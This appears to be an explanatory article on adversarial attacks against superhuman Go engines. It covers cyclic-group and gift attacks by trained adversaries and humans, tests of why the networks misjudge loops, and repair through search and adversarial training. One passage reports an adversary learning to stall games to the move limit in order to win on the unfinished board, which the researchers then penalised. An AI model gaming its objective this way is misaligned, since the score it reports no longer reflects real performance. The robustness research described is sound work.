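His main opponent was JBXKata005, a customised version of KataGo that had no connection with the team. It was ranked 9 dan on the KGS server and was the strongest bot available there at the time. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games under the server's normal conditions. In the other game he captured the cyclic group, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. With so few games, the result is compatible with a true win rate as low as about 68 per cent, but players of his level would normally expect to win almost none.

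In one of these wins, Pelrine had set up the frame of the cyclic group by move 41 and loosely surrounded it by move 133. By move 189 the group could no longer escape, though it still had several liberties. The capture took nearly 40 more moves. Some of those may have been irrelevant to the fight, so the count isn't directly comparable with the adversary's averages of six to eight moves. Still, the bot had clearly lost the group long before it resigned.

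Pelrine also beat JBXKata005 after giving it three, five and nine handicap stones. With nine, the bot's extra stones surrounded the inner group from the start, which made that group slightly harder to set up. He had encircled the bot's group by move 141, but left so many gaps that the bot could easily have made two eyes or captured important white stones around the group. The bot did neither, lost the group and resigned.

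Search did not reliably protect KataGo against Pelrine either. He beat a new KataGo network, probably at least as strong as Latest, when it was searching with 100,000 visits per move. He had the inner group in place by move 36. By move 95 he had created a position in which KataGo's best move was to fill the gap in the loop, so completing the loop was not itself a blunder, and KataGo could still have defended it. Pelrine had surrounded the loop by move 122, and by move 210 KataGo could not save any of its stones in that part of the board.

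He also beat Leela Zero, another open-source engine, at 100,000 visits. In a longer series against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits he won six games out of nine, so he couldn't make the attack work every time. (In 2024 he beat a repaired version of KataGo too, though only at one visit per move, as *Adversarial policies in Go* records.)

The commenter under Gleave and colleagues' article thinks the adversary is much more reliable than most people at getting KataGo to form the loop, because it has trained against KataGo so often and has learned which moves KataGo is likely to play. The commenter thinks people are better at finishing. Once they reach a winning position, they close off nearly every way for KataGo to recover, so they would still win if it suddenly defended well.

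### Can weaker players do it?

Vice reported in 2023 that even intermediate players could exploit the blind spot. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* says its readers probably couldn't, because the attacker needs good basic Go skills. The public evidence is mainly a few reports by players on internet forums.

In the Online Go Server forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, one player got a KataGo bot to let a large group die but still lost, having neglected the rest of the board. Another posted a win against a KataGo bot limited to 50 playouts (roughly equivalent to visits). In a separate thread, *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, gennan reported that a 5-kyu player, a middling amateur, had won with the trick about two months before the news of Pelrine's wins. Gennan linked to the Online Go Server thread, so this may well be the same 50-playout game.

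If so, a middling amateur has beaten KataGo with very little search. Wang and colleagues estimate that Latest needs about 128 visits to be superhuman, so this win would not show that such a player can beat a superhuman engine. Tony Wang also mentions someone on the Chinese video site Bilibili who appears to have beaten several versions of KataGo after giving them nine stones, but does not give that player's rank.

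Beginners probably cannot copy the cyclic attack. *Champion Model Is No Go*, an article about the earlier passing attack, reports that a novice who beat the adversary could not beat KataGo by copying the adversary's strategy. The cyclic attack is easier for people to understand but demands more skill at fighting. Nobody seems to have run a controlled test in which players of different ranks learn the cyclic attack and try it against the same engine, so the lowest rank at which it works is unknown.

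### Other engines

The adversary had trained only against KataGo, but Wang and colleagues also ran it unchanged against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. This was difficult because the adversary still used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's moves during search, so its predictions were often wrong. Both engines also used enough search to win most of their games against Latest at 128 visits.

The adversary won 8 of 132 games (6.1 per cent) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5 per cent) against ELF OpenGo. These win rates are far below its results against KataGo, but a beginner should win practically no games against either engine. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang calculates that a player who won 3.5 per cent of games against the world's top human would have a rating of about 3245, enough for a place in the top 250. The adversary's wins came from cyclic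 attacks. FAR AI's *Transfer* lists wins over Leela Zero by 354.5 and 367.5 points, which, with a komi of 6.5, means the winner ended up with all 361 points on the board.

The commenter under Gleave and colleagues' article argues that the adversary seldom beat other engines because, although they share KataGo's weakness, they choose differently when several moves are about equally good. The adversary had learned sequences that work against the moves KataGo tends to choose. Another engine might happen to play a move that spoils the trap, even if its evaluation showed no sign of danger. Human attackers seem to rely less on how one engine plays, which fits with Pelrine's success against Leela Zero.

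Other people have since used the attack against several more engines. The evidence differs from engine to engine:

| Engine | Unmodified adversary | Human attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | 8 wins in 132 games, at up to 40,000 visits | Pelrine won at 100,000 visits and took 6 of 9 games at 4,096 |
| ELF OpenGo | 5 wins in 142 games, at 80,000 playouts | Successful attacks reported |
| FineArt | No result reported | Successful attacks reported |
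| Sai | No result reported | Successful attacks reported |
| Golaxy | No result reported | Listed as vulnerable, with no details of a human win |

Wang and colleagues report the human successes against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai without giving scores or the players' ranks. FAR AI's *Vision transformer* lists Golaxy, a strong Chinese engine, among the programs that cyclic attacks work against, but does not describe any games. Tony Wang had earlier pointed to a video in which Golaxy and FineArt misjudge prepared positions containing cyclic groups. He acknowledged that an engine can misjudge such a position even if no opponent can lure it into one from an empty board.

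Well before the adversary existed, KataGo's developer, Wu, had seen other engines misjudge cyclic groups as KataGo did. In the *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* thread, where he posts as lightvector, he recalls finding the error in Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and, he thinks, MiniGo in about 2020 or 2021. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness to win games before their program did.

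## Why does the engine misjudge these positions?

KataGo is often almost certain of winning until just before it loses its cyclic group. Wang and colleagues measured how wrong its predictions were at each stage of the game, using the cross-entropy loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the predicted probability of the actual result. Losing after predicting a 50 per cent chance of winning gives a loss of 0.69, and losing after predicting 99 per cent gives 4.6. In games that the adversary won against Latest at 4,096 visits, KataGo's average loss stayed above its usual self-play level for most of the game and came close to that level only about 40 to 50 moves from the end. The adversary's predictions changed much more slowly and were less confident.

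KataGo's search corrects the mistake late, probably because it relies on the value head. The value head overrates KataGo's chances in most of the searched positions where the cyclic group is still on the board, and averaging these evaluations doesn't remove the error. The average changes once enough simulations reach the capture, which may not happen until a move or two before the group is captured in the game.

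### Breaking the loop changes the evaluation

To check whether the loop causes the error, Wang and colleagues made pairs of nearly identical positions. One position in each pair had a complete cyclic group. In the other, they broke the loop or left it unfinished by changing the colour of one stone or two adjacent stones, or by moving one stone one point. They chose changes that left the rest of the position almost the same, including which groups were alive, who was ahead and what the best move was.

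One pair came from a game between a member of the team and KataGo. The cyclic group was already dead, so KataGo was losing with or without the complete loop. Changing one stone altered the score by at most one point and did not affect any group's liberty count. Yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. They did the same with a simpler pair that the team built by hand, where the change did not affect the score.

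This is good evidence that the loop matters. Both positions in the pair have a large dead group and an unusual board, so those features can't explain the difference. In a comment under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu similarly argues that KataGo solves other life-and-death problems with liberties inside a group but consistently fails when the group forms a large loop.

The team's Go expert thinks KataGo's network probably treats a cyclic group as a loop even when one stone is missing.

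### Where the error appears in the network

Wang and colleagues then examined the network's activations, the numbers that each layer computes and passes to the next. In Latest, each of the main layers has 256 channels, and each channel is a 19 by 19 grid with one number for every point on the board.

Wang and colleagues first compared how nine versions of the network processed the loop position from the real game, without search: Latest, four earlier versions and four later ones. The two newest had trained partly on cyclic positions, which Wu added after learning of the attack. The newest version differed little from Latest up to about layer 11, but the difference became pronounced at around layer 16, and especially at layers 21 and 22. Versions without the special training stayed closer to Latest, so ordinary further training does not explain the difference. They conclude that the misjudgement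 probably arises in the later layers, perhaps around layer 21.

They also compared how Latest alone processed the two positions in each pair. Breaking the loop changed two or three channels at layer 26 across the whole board. The same channels had stood out in the comparison between Latest and the newest version.

| Pair of positions | Change between them | State of the group | Difference in the layer 26 channels |
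|---|---|---|---|
| Built by hand | Two stones change colour | Dead | Strong |
| Game between a team member and KataGo | One stone changes colour | Dead | Strong |
| Adapted from one of the adversary's games | One stone moves by a point | Alive | Visible but weaker |
| Control from the same game | One stone moves, but the loop is broken in both positions | Not a loop | Nothing unusual |

The error may start before layer 26. Wang and colleagues point out that the networks had already diverged in earlier layers, so these channels at layer 26 may only be where the error has its strongest effect.

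The results would also make sense if the channels carried information about who is winning. Breaking the loop sharply changes KataGo's evaluation when the group is dead, and should change it less when the group is safe anyway. The sign of the activations also depends on whose turn it is, as it might for such a signal. If the channels do carry this information, they would show the same pattern whatever had caused the misjudgement. Researchers could test this by replacing the channels' values in a loop position with those from the same position with the loop broken, and checking whether the evaluation improved. Wang and colleagues suggest intervening on the channels as a possible way to make the network more robust.

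### Wu's explanation: counting the same thing twice

Wu suggests that the network has learned a way of judging groups that works on ordinary shapes but fails on loops. KataGo's network is convolutional, so most of its layers calculate each point's new values from the values at that point and its close neighbours. Information about a liberty on one side of a large group therefore takes many layers to reach the other side. Wu hypothesises that when this information travels round a loop, the network can't detect that it has returned to a point already counted, so it counts the same liberties again and judges the group to be very safe.

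An invented example shows how this could happen. Twelve black stones form a line, and each has one liberty that no other stone shares. A simple procedure counts the group's liberties in rounds. In each round, every stone passes each neighbour the sum of its own liberty and the numbers its other neighbours passed to it in the previous round. Each stone's total is its own liberty plus the numbers it has just received. After 11 rounds every stone has the correct total of 12, and further rounds don't change it.

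Now suppose the twelve stones form a ring. After *t* rounds, each stone's total includes itself and *t* stones in each direction, so it is 2*t* + 1. After six rounds the total is already 13, because it includes the stone on the opposite side twice. After 20 rounds it is 41, although the ring still has only 12 liberties.

A correct procedure would have to record what it had already counted, which takes more memory. Programmers make the same mistake when they write code that follows links from point to point without recording where it has been. Such code works on branching structures but fails on loops. Large loops are rare in Go, so self-play does little to train a network in the more complicated procedure. Wu offered this explanation as an intuition, without direct evidence that KataGo's network works this way.

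A comment under *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, an article about the Leela Zero engine, applies the same idea to eyes. If the network counted one eye, or part of one, several times round a loop, it would treat the group as having at least two. In training, groups with two eyes almost always survive regardless of what surrounds them, so the network would predict survival with high confidence. Overcounting liberties should have a less consistent effect, because a group with many liberties can still die if it has no eyes and the groups around it are safe.

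A mistake about eyes also fits the timing of KataGo's errors better than a mistake about liberties. KataGo's inputs mark every stone whose group has one, two or three liberties, so the network is given the correct count once the group is nearly captured. Yet KataGo can remain confident until one move before the capture. A group with two single-point eyes and no other liberties has only two liberties but is safe, so a network that wrongly credited the cyclic group with two eyes could consider it safe despite the low count.

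Both versions explain why the failure is specific to loops and why KataGo overestimates rather than underestimates the group's safety. But the activation analysis didn't identify any part of the network that counts liberties or eyes, so neither version has been confirmed.

### Other possible causes

Convolution was an obvious possible cause. The open-source engines vulnerable to cyclic attacks all used convolutional networks, and the closed-source ones, Golaxy and FineArt, probably did too. If convolution makes it hard to judge a shape that extends across much of the board, all of them could share the weakness. The attack's developers tried convolutional networks in which each layer reads a larger area, but these did no better. That test was inconclusive because the networks had learned from old KataGo games and could have picked up KataGo's mistakes.

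Convolution may not be the whole problem, because the adversary's much smaller network is also convolutional, yet it predicts the results of these games more steadily than KataGo does. But the team suspects that the adversary sometimes misjudges cyclic groups too, so it may have learned only that it usually beats KataGo from such positions.

Another possible cause is that KataGo rarely encounters large cyclic groups in self-play. Similar gaps have caused other weaknesses. Several engines misplayed a complicated opening called the Flying Dagger, and KataGo improved at it after its developers added many examples to its training. But rarity alone doesn't explain why KataGo is so confidently wrong in one direction. Later versions trained on cyclic positions kept losing to new cyclic attacks, which suggests that training on more examples is not enough, at least in the numbers used.

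The problem could also be a general one in deep learning. Go networks have long struggled with ladders, sequences in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board, threatening to capture it at every move. Beginners learn to read ladders early, but engines could get them wrong even when they searched thousands of positions per move. Networks also occasionally miss that a very large group is about to run out of liberties. In both cases, the right answer depends on following simple connections over a long distance. To deal with these problems, KataGo uses ordinary code to work out ladders and low liberty counts, then gives the results to the network. Wang and colleagues note that programmers can only do this for weaknesses they already know about.

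More than one of these explanations could be true, because self-play determines which positions the network learns from and the network's design affects what it learns from them. If loops are both rare in self-play and hard for the network to represent, it could learn a shortcut whose failures almost never appear in self-play.

### An engine without convolution

Tseng and colleagues tested the role of convolution by training a new engine without it. They replaced the main body of KataGo's network with a vision transformer, a type of network originally developed for images. The transformer divides the board into patches of two by two points, and in every layer each patch can use information from any other, however far away. The new engine kept KataGo's inputs, output heads and search method, but it learned only from games against itself, so it could not have inherited the weakness by copying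 a convolutional engine. Wu had said beforehand that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better.

The network started with 4 layers, then grew to 8 and finally 16, with each larger network first learning from the smaller ones' games. Tseng and colleagues report 563 GPU-days of training compute, which is an estimate for efficient settings. They actually used 1,247 GPU-days because they ran the network at unnecessarily high numerical precision. For comparison, they trained a 10-block convolutional network from scratch. It became about as strong as the 8-layer transformer, which had five times as many parameters.

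The 16-layer engine's strength was checked in three ways. Games against versions of KataGo gave it an estimated Elo of 3863 at 32,768 visits, just below the highest rating any human had reached (3877). At 65,536 visits, the estimate was 3974. Both estimates are based on the rating of 2738 for Latest without search, so any error in that rating affects them.

A version of the engine also played 1,000 ranked games on the KGS server and reached ninth place. It used 65,536 visits, but ran 64 search threads at once to save time, which lowered its estimated Elo to 3848. The same version then played three games against professionals. According to FAR AI, it beat Yilun Yang, a 7-dan professional, by 12 points. It lost its first game to Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional, after misplaying the Flying Dagger opening. Li agreed to avoid that opening in a second game, which the engine won by 4 points. Three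 games are a very small sample, and Li had only five minutes plus overtime for each of his. The results support the claim that the engine plays at a strong professional level, but whether it is superhuman at 65,536 visits depends on the Elo estimate.

The original adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5 per cent of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained it further against the transformer. The retrained adversary won 78 per cent of games when the transformer used 65,536 visits, again by capturing cyclic groups.

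FAR AI reports that in one of these games, the transformer captured the stones inside its loop, which would normally save the loop. The adversary then moved back into the empty space, built another inner group and captured the loop anyway. Pelrine also beat the version that had played the professionals, using a cyclic attack without computer help. He found this easier than attacking the KataGo networks trained to resist such attacks.

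Including its original training against KataGo, the adversary had used 2,632 GPU-days, nearly five times the 563 used for the transformer. The additional training alone would have taken 409 GPU-days with efficient settings, about 73 per cent of the transformer's total, but actually took 711. The experiment shows that the transformer has the weakness, but gives little evidence of how much compute someone would need to find it without starting from an existing cyclic attack.

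### What the transformer result rules out

The weakness also occurs in transformers, so convolution is not necessary for it. The new adversary also beat the convolutional comparison network, so the fault it exploits is not peculiar to transformers. In both networks the weakness appeared early in training and did not fade as they became stronger. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, so transformers may be slightly more resistant, and convolution could make the weakness worse.

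Tseng and colleagues conclude that adding a few layers to the 16-layer transformer would probably not remove the weakness, though they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer or a different design would. If the transformer had too few layers to judge a loop that covers much of the board, it should do better on small boards. But the adversary could still beat it on 13 by 13 boards, and Tseng and colleagues built an 11 by 11 position that it misjudged at 512 visits. Black was winning, but over ten trials the engine gave White an average winning chance of 79.9 per cent. Changing one stone to break the loop reduced this to 1.7 per cent, which was about right. With 2,048 visits, the engine also evaluated the original position correctly, giving White 6.5 per cent.

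The result is also consistent with a version of Wu's explanation. A transformer can compare distant patches directly, but to judge a group it still has to work out which stones connect to which. It might do this over several layers and count the same liberties or eyes more than once. The experiment weakens only one part of the explanation, the idea that a network has to be convolutional to make this mistake.

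Tseng and colleagues mention ResTNet, another group's network that combines convolution with a transformer. It handled a set of cyclic positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but remained vulnerable. A network's design therefore seems to affect how severe the weakness is.

Tseng and colleagues think the remaining cause is either AlphaZero-style training or deep learning more generally. They consider self-play a likely cause because it may leave positions with loops largely unexplored. The transformer experiment can't test this, because it changed the network but kept self-play. The opposite experiment would keep KataGo's network and train it against a varied population of opponents. Tseng and colleagues suggest that this kind of training might uncover cyclic attacks without being given examples of them. If the resulting engine judged loops correctly, that would be evidence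 that self-play is the main cause.

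## Can more search or more training remove the failure?

Developers can let KataGo search more before each move, or train it on the positions it gets wrong, without first understanding why it fails. Both remedies make known attacks less successful, but new attacks have beaten every repaired version that researchers have tested.

### What more search achieves

Exhaustive search would never lose a won position, but no computer can do it for Go. At feasible amounts of search, the cyclic adversary's win rate falls slowly, from 97 per cent at 4,096 visits to 72 per cent at 10 million.

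Even this fall may not mean that KataGo judges loops better when it searches more. Wang and colleagues point out that the adversary's predictions of KataGo's moves ignore KataGo's search, so they get worse as KataGo searches more. KataGo with a very deep search also differs from the opponents the adversary trained against. Deeper search might also lead KataGo to form fewer loops without making it better at defending them.

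To rule out these explanations, the team's Go expert took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits. In each, he found the last position from which KataGo could still have won, choosing positions with clearly right and wrong moves. KataGo then analysed these positions with more visits. Some of its choices were inconclusive, usually because it made a threat that only postponed the decision.

| KataGo's visits | Winning move | Inconclusive move | Losing move |
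|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 (original game) | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

The sample is small, and KataGo's choices vary somewhat from run to run. Because KataGo had played all of these positions wrongly, it might have corrected a few on a second attempt without extra search. But chance is unlikely to explain an improvement from none to eight, so extra search helps KataGo find the right move.

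The adversary can set longer traps when KataGo searches more. Its traps averaged 6.4 moves against KataGo at 1,600 visits and 8.4 moves at 10 million. Six of the 25 traps sampled at 1,600 visits were three moves long, while none at 10 million was shorter than five.

Wang and colleagues tested those six short traps separately. KataGo found the winning move in none of them at 5,000 visits, in two at 50,000 and in five at 500,000. It still missed the sixth at 1 million visits and solved it at 2.5 million. Three moves is not far to look ahead, so the difficulty can't be depth alone. KataGo's search puts most of its visits into moves that its network rates highly, and the network rates the group as safe.

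Longer traps take much more search to detect. If KataGo seriously considered five moves at every turn, looking two moves further ahead would take 5 × 5 = 25 times as many visits. The adversary can make its trap two moves longer just by preparing it a little earlier.

The expert also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1 million visits and gave KataGo 1 billion visits to find a winning move. It chose a losing move in all five. A billion visits is around a hundred times what engines typically use in tournaments against each other. The positions are probably harder than average, because KataGo had already lost those games with a deep search, but they show that no practical amount of search would make it safe. More search protects KataGo from short traps and makes the attacker work harder, but a long enough trap still works because search doesn't correct the network's misjudgement.

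### KataGo's first repair

The other remedy is adversarial training, which adds examples of known attacks to a system's training so that it learns to resist them. Wu began doing this with KataGo in December 2022, starting about 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. He chose these positions by hand from the adversary's games and spent several hours adding contrasting versions, such as the same group with a different number of liberties.

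The repair worked well against the original adversary. That adversary had won all 50 games against the last network from before the repair, with KataGo playing at 200 visits. Against a May 2023 network, it won only 5.9 per cent of 2,000 games when KataGo had no search, and none of 50 when KataGo used 32 visits. Networks of different sizes improved at about the same rate.

However, the original adversary was a fixed attack, meaning it had not changed in response to the repair. Wang and colleagues then turned it into an adaptive attack by training it further against the repaired networks. After 1,155 more GPU-days, it won 47 per cent of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and seven of 40 at 100,000 visits. It still captured cyclic groups, though in the sample game the loop had moved from the corner to the middle of one side.

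The new training lowered the adversary's win rate against the unrepaired Latest network from 97.3 to 55.8 per cent, so the adversary had adapted to the repaired network rather than become a better attacker in general.

Progress was also slow. Wang and colleagues stopped the run because of a conference deadline, and two crashes had wasted some of the computation. They guessed from the shape of the training curve that winning more than 90 per cent of games at 4,096 visits might take about 10,000 GPU-days. They thought it plausible that much more adversarial training could raise the compute needed to exploit KataGo to an impractical level.

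### New attacks on newer networks

Tseng and colleagues tested that possibility on KataGo networks from December 2023 and May 2024. By then, online players had found other cyclic positions, and the share of games starting from such positions had grown to a few tenths of a per cent. Measured by data since the repair began, the December network had 3.3 times as much adversarial training as the May 2023 network, and the May 2024 network had 4.7 times as much. Tseng and colleagues estimate that both newer networks are superhuman with only 64 visits.

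The team trained two adversaries against the December 2023 network. The gift-adversary started from a checkpoint of the original adversary saved before it had learned to use cyclic groups, to encourage a different kind of attack. The continuous-adversary started from the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network. It is named for how it was trained: over several months, the team kept replacing its opponent with KataGo's latest network.

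In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the continuous-adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65 to 3 per cent, and the gift-adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained a third adversary, the big-adversary, against the May 2024 network. Its cyclic groups are longer and larger than the original ones.

| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits | Adversary's wins | Adversary's training compute as a share of KataGo's |
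|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 (Latest) | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Original, trained further | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | Continuous | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Continuous | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Big | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Big | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The compute shares include any training that an adversary inherited from an earlier one. Excluding that training, the big-adversary took only 293 GPU-days, or 0.7 per cent of the compute used to train its victim. That is far below the earlier guess of 10,000 GPU-days, even though the May 2024 network had received much more adversarial training. The figures aren't directly comparable because the guess was for a 90 per cent win rate against a different network. The big-adversary also trained more often on full-size boards and against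 a version of KataGo set up more like the one in the final tests. Still, after more than a year of repairs, someone who already had an old attack could train a new one with little compute.

The adversaries' win rates at 4,096 visits rise from 47 to 65 and then 75 per cent across the repaired networks. This does not mean that adversarial training made KataGo easier to beat, because the adversaries had different amounts of training and different settings, and the big-adversary was still improving when the team stopped training it. But there is no sign in these rates that KataGo was close to being safe.

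Tseng and colleagues suspect that the repairs left the attacker with fewer shapes that worked inside the loop. The continuous-adversary built nearly the same shape there in every game, while the original adversary had varied it.

### The gift attack

The gift-adversary wins by getting KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. Go players call the pattern sending two, returning one. Suppose KataGo has one stone in a small space inside the adversary's position. KataGo adds a second stone beside it, and the adversary captures both with a single move. KataGo could normally take back the stone that made the capture, but the superko rule forbids it here because it would restore the board position from before KataGo added the second stone. The adversary arranges the surrounding stones so that the exchange revives one of its dead groups, and KataGo loses the game as a result.

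KataGo had trained under superko rules, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves that superko makes illegal. Offering the stones would not have helped KataGo even without superko. A person would just connect them instead.

Before the adversary found this attack, it learned to prolong ko fights until the game reached the 900-move limit, when the program scored the unfinished board. Tseng and colleagues worried that it would learn to stall whenever it was ahead on the unfinished board but would have lost if play continued. They began counting stalled games as losses, which reduced the share of games that stalled from 59 to 22 per cent. They then penalised stalled games more than the heaviest normal defeat, and the adversary stopped stalling.

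More search is a much better defence against the gift attack than against a cyclic one. The gift adversary's win rate drops sharply once KataGo uses more than 1,024 visits. A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research, compares the gift attack to a horizon problem, in which the disaster lies just beyond what the network can predict. The comparison fits because only a small, fixed number of moves separate the gift from the loss, so a somewhat deeper search finds the danger. In a cyclic attack, the adversary can increase the number of moves before the loss.

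The attack also depends heavily on the opponent. The gift-adversary won no games against Latest or the vision transformer, even when they used only 4 visits. Yet Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudged the positions this adversary creates. The weakness seems to be old, but the adversary had learned to lead only one particular network into those positions.

Pelrine used the gift attack to beat a repaired KataGo at one visit per move, but he failed with it at 256 and 512 visits. KataGo offers the gift only if it rates the move highly but searches that part of the board too little to find what follows, and a person cannot easily control that balance.

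He did better with cyclic attacks on the same December 2023 network. Copying the continuous-adversary, he needed more than 20 attempts to beat KataGo at 512 visits. In the game he won, his final threat against the loop was also a natural move for another purpose, which may be why KataGo failed to detect the danger. Copying the big-adversary was easier, and he won on his third attempt against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

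### KataGo since May 2024

According to the news list on KataGo's training website, its developers released the first of a larger series of networks, called b28, on 2 May 2024. They expected it to be much stronger than the series Tseng and colleagues had attacked. Tseng's team did not test b28 because they would have had to adapt their software to a new version of KataGo.

The engine has also changed. Version 1.16.0, released in April 2025, began recording data that might help improve the search. Version 1.16.5, announced in KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) and released in May 2026, added experimental tools for training transformers. According to KataGo's release notes, the playing engine could not yet use them. AI Sensei, a company that provides Go analysis, reports in *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that KataGo has since released a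 transformer design and that AI Sensei's servers now use the strongest such network. The company describes the network as significantly stronger, with fewer mistakes in complicated fights.

There are no known adversarial tests of the b28 or transformer networks, so the May 2024 network is the latest with a known result. Better play in ordinary fights would not show that the newer networks can judge loops. The vision transformer that Tseng and colleagues built had the cyclic weakness, so a change of design alone may not remove it. But their transformer had never trained on cyclic positions, which KataGo's developers began using in 2022, so KataGo's own transformers may perform differently.

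### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's official training used few cyclic positions, partly to protect its strength in ordinary games. Tseng and colleagues ran a more intensive version, iterated adversarial training, in which an engine and an adversary take turns learning to beat each other. They started with Latest and the original cyclic-adversary.

In each round, the engine first trained against a frozen copy of the current adversary. These games made up 18 per cent of the total, and the rest were ordinary self-play to preserve the engine's general skill. When the engine's win rate stopped improving, the team froze it and trained the adversary to beat it. They repeated this nine times. Unlike Wu's method, this process did not need an expert to choose positions by hand.

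The engine learned each defence quickly, winning more than 95 per cent of games at 256 visits. It also kept beating all the earlier adversaries, probably because its training data still included games from every previous round. But it rarely reached 100 per cent, even though its opponents were very poor players, and it lost many more games when it searched only a little.

The adversaries kept using cyclic attacks but varied the shape inside the loop. The second adversary built a very large inner group, while the fourth through sixth built small ones. The seventh and eighth used one to three ko fights inside the loop. The ninth also tried ko fights, then settled on a small diamond of stones. Tseng and colleagues think a person who could beat one of these attacks could almost certainly beat them all, but the engine responded more as if they were separate problems.

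After the ninth defence, the team trained the adversary once more. It then won 59 per cent of games against the final engine at 4,096 visits and 42 per cent at 65,536, although it had trained against engines using no more than 512 visits. Its total compute was 26 per cent of the engine's. It also beat the engines from all the earlier rounds, including three whose own adversaries had done poorly. Those adversaries had probably done poorly because they got stuck in training, not because the three engines were unusually secure.

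The final adversary also won 36 per cent of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, without having trained against it. Wu's positions and the nine rounds of games contained different examples of the same kind of attack, and training on either left some of the same weaknesses.

### Two fresh attackers

An adversary that has followed the engine through nine rounds might have advantages that a real attacker would lack. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two more adversaries against the final engine, without access to the intermediate versions.

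The atari-adversary is named for the many stones it leaves in atari. It started from the same early checkpoint as the gift-adversary and used just under 5 per cent of the engine's compute. It won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits, but only 4 per cent at 4,096.

The adversary gets the engine to build a long cyclic group that includes bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones separated by two empty points, and it is normally a secure connection because if an opponent plays on one point, the owner can play on the other. At the end of the attack, the adversary threatens to cut one of these joints. The engine connects it, which uses up a liberty the group needed, and the adversary captures the whole group. The engine could have saved the group by capturing one of the many stones in atari.

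The other attacker, the stall-adversary, started from the original cyclic-adversary and needed only 211 more GPU-days of training. It won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits and 5 per cent at 4,096. It passes for its first few moves. When it plays Black, this works only because a KataGo setting stops the engine from passing in reply. Without that setting, KataGo could pass as White and win on komi. Tseng and colleagues think the adversary would probably have found another cyclic attack if they had trained it with the setting turned off.

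Neither new attack works when KataGo searches deeply, so iterated training did give some protection. The two adversaries might have improved with more training, but their progress had slowed by the time the team stopped training them. Whether a slowed run will recover is hard to predict. The original cyclic adversary's run did, after several hundred GPU-days of little progress. The ninth-round adversary's wins at 65,536 visits show that the final engine can still lose even with that much search.

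The adversaries searched more than the engine, using 600 visits to its 512, but this was not the main reason they won. Even with no search, the gift, atari and stall adversaries won between 13 and 29 per cent of games against opponents using 512 visits.

### The price of the defence

The final engine was about 107 Elo points weaker than Latest when both used 4,096 visits, and it lost 66 per cent of their games. It was still far above human level, with an estimated rating of 5017. Robustness need not reduce strength in principle, because perfect play in Go would be both as strong and as hard to exploit as possible, but this training method did reduce it.

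Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 used to learn to resist them. Each attack took between 238 and 1,195 GPU-days, and each defence between 8 and 85. Attacks needed so much compute that finding a strong one in every round was impractical. The team stopped training the fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries before they had faced engines using more than 32 visits. The engine may have learned little from defending against such weak attacks.

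### Three definitions of robustness

Whether these repairs count as successful depends on what "robust" means. Tseng and colleagues propose three definitions.

The first is human robustness. An engine is human-robust against a given set of opponents if a person of ordinary skill could not consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result by taking over from it, even at a moment chosen by an observer who knows everything about the game. In Go, a better result would normally mean winning a game that the engine was about to lose. The word "intentionally" excludes lucky habits, such as a beginner's habit of capturing stones that are already dead.

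None of the repaired engines meets this standard. In most of the cyclic attacks, a person could capture the inner group first. Tseng and colleagues judge from the positions that an amateur could defend successfully virtually every time, but they did not test this with amateurs. The definition also gives the person a hint that something is wrong, by asking them to take over at a particular moment, but the right moves are so simple that this probably matters little.

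Their second definition, training-compute robustness at level *p*, is the least compute needed to train an adversary that wins at least a share 1 − *p* of its games while using no more compute per move than the engine. At the 50 per cent level, the adversary must win at least half. Nobody can test every way of training an adversary, so experiments can only show that this minimum is no higher than the least compute used to train a successful adversary so far. At the 50 per cent level, the minimum also can't exceed the compute used to train the engine, because anyone could use that much to train an equally good player and win half the games.

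The third, inference-compute robustness, is how quickly an engine overcomes an attack as its search increases. For comparison, Tseng and colleagues measured how quickly each engine improved against a copy of itself limited to a fixed number of visits. If an engine needs more search to beat a beginner-level adversary than to beat its own copy, search is not correcting the problem efficiently.

| Repaired engine | Human robustness | Training compute of known attacks that win at least half, as a share of the engine's | Inference-compute robustness |
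|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Fails | 6% at 512 visits; 13% at 4,096 | Fairly good against the gift attack, poor against the strongest cyclic attacks |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Fails | 9% at 65,536 visits | Poor against the big-adversary |
| Final engine after nine rounds | Fails | 5% at 512 visits; 26% at 4,096 | Fairly good against the atari attack, poor against the ninth-round adversary |

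The compute needed for an attack has risen less than it might seem. The original attack used 10 per cent as much compute as Latest's training and won most games at 10 million visits. The 26 per cent needed at 4,096 visits is a real increase, but the 9 per cent needed for the May 2024 network is no higher than the original figure. The big-adversary took 3,671 GPU-days in total, compared with 2,223 for the original adversary, but all except 293 of its GPU-days came from earlier training.

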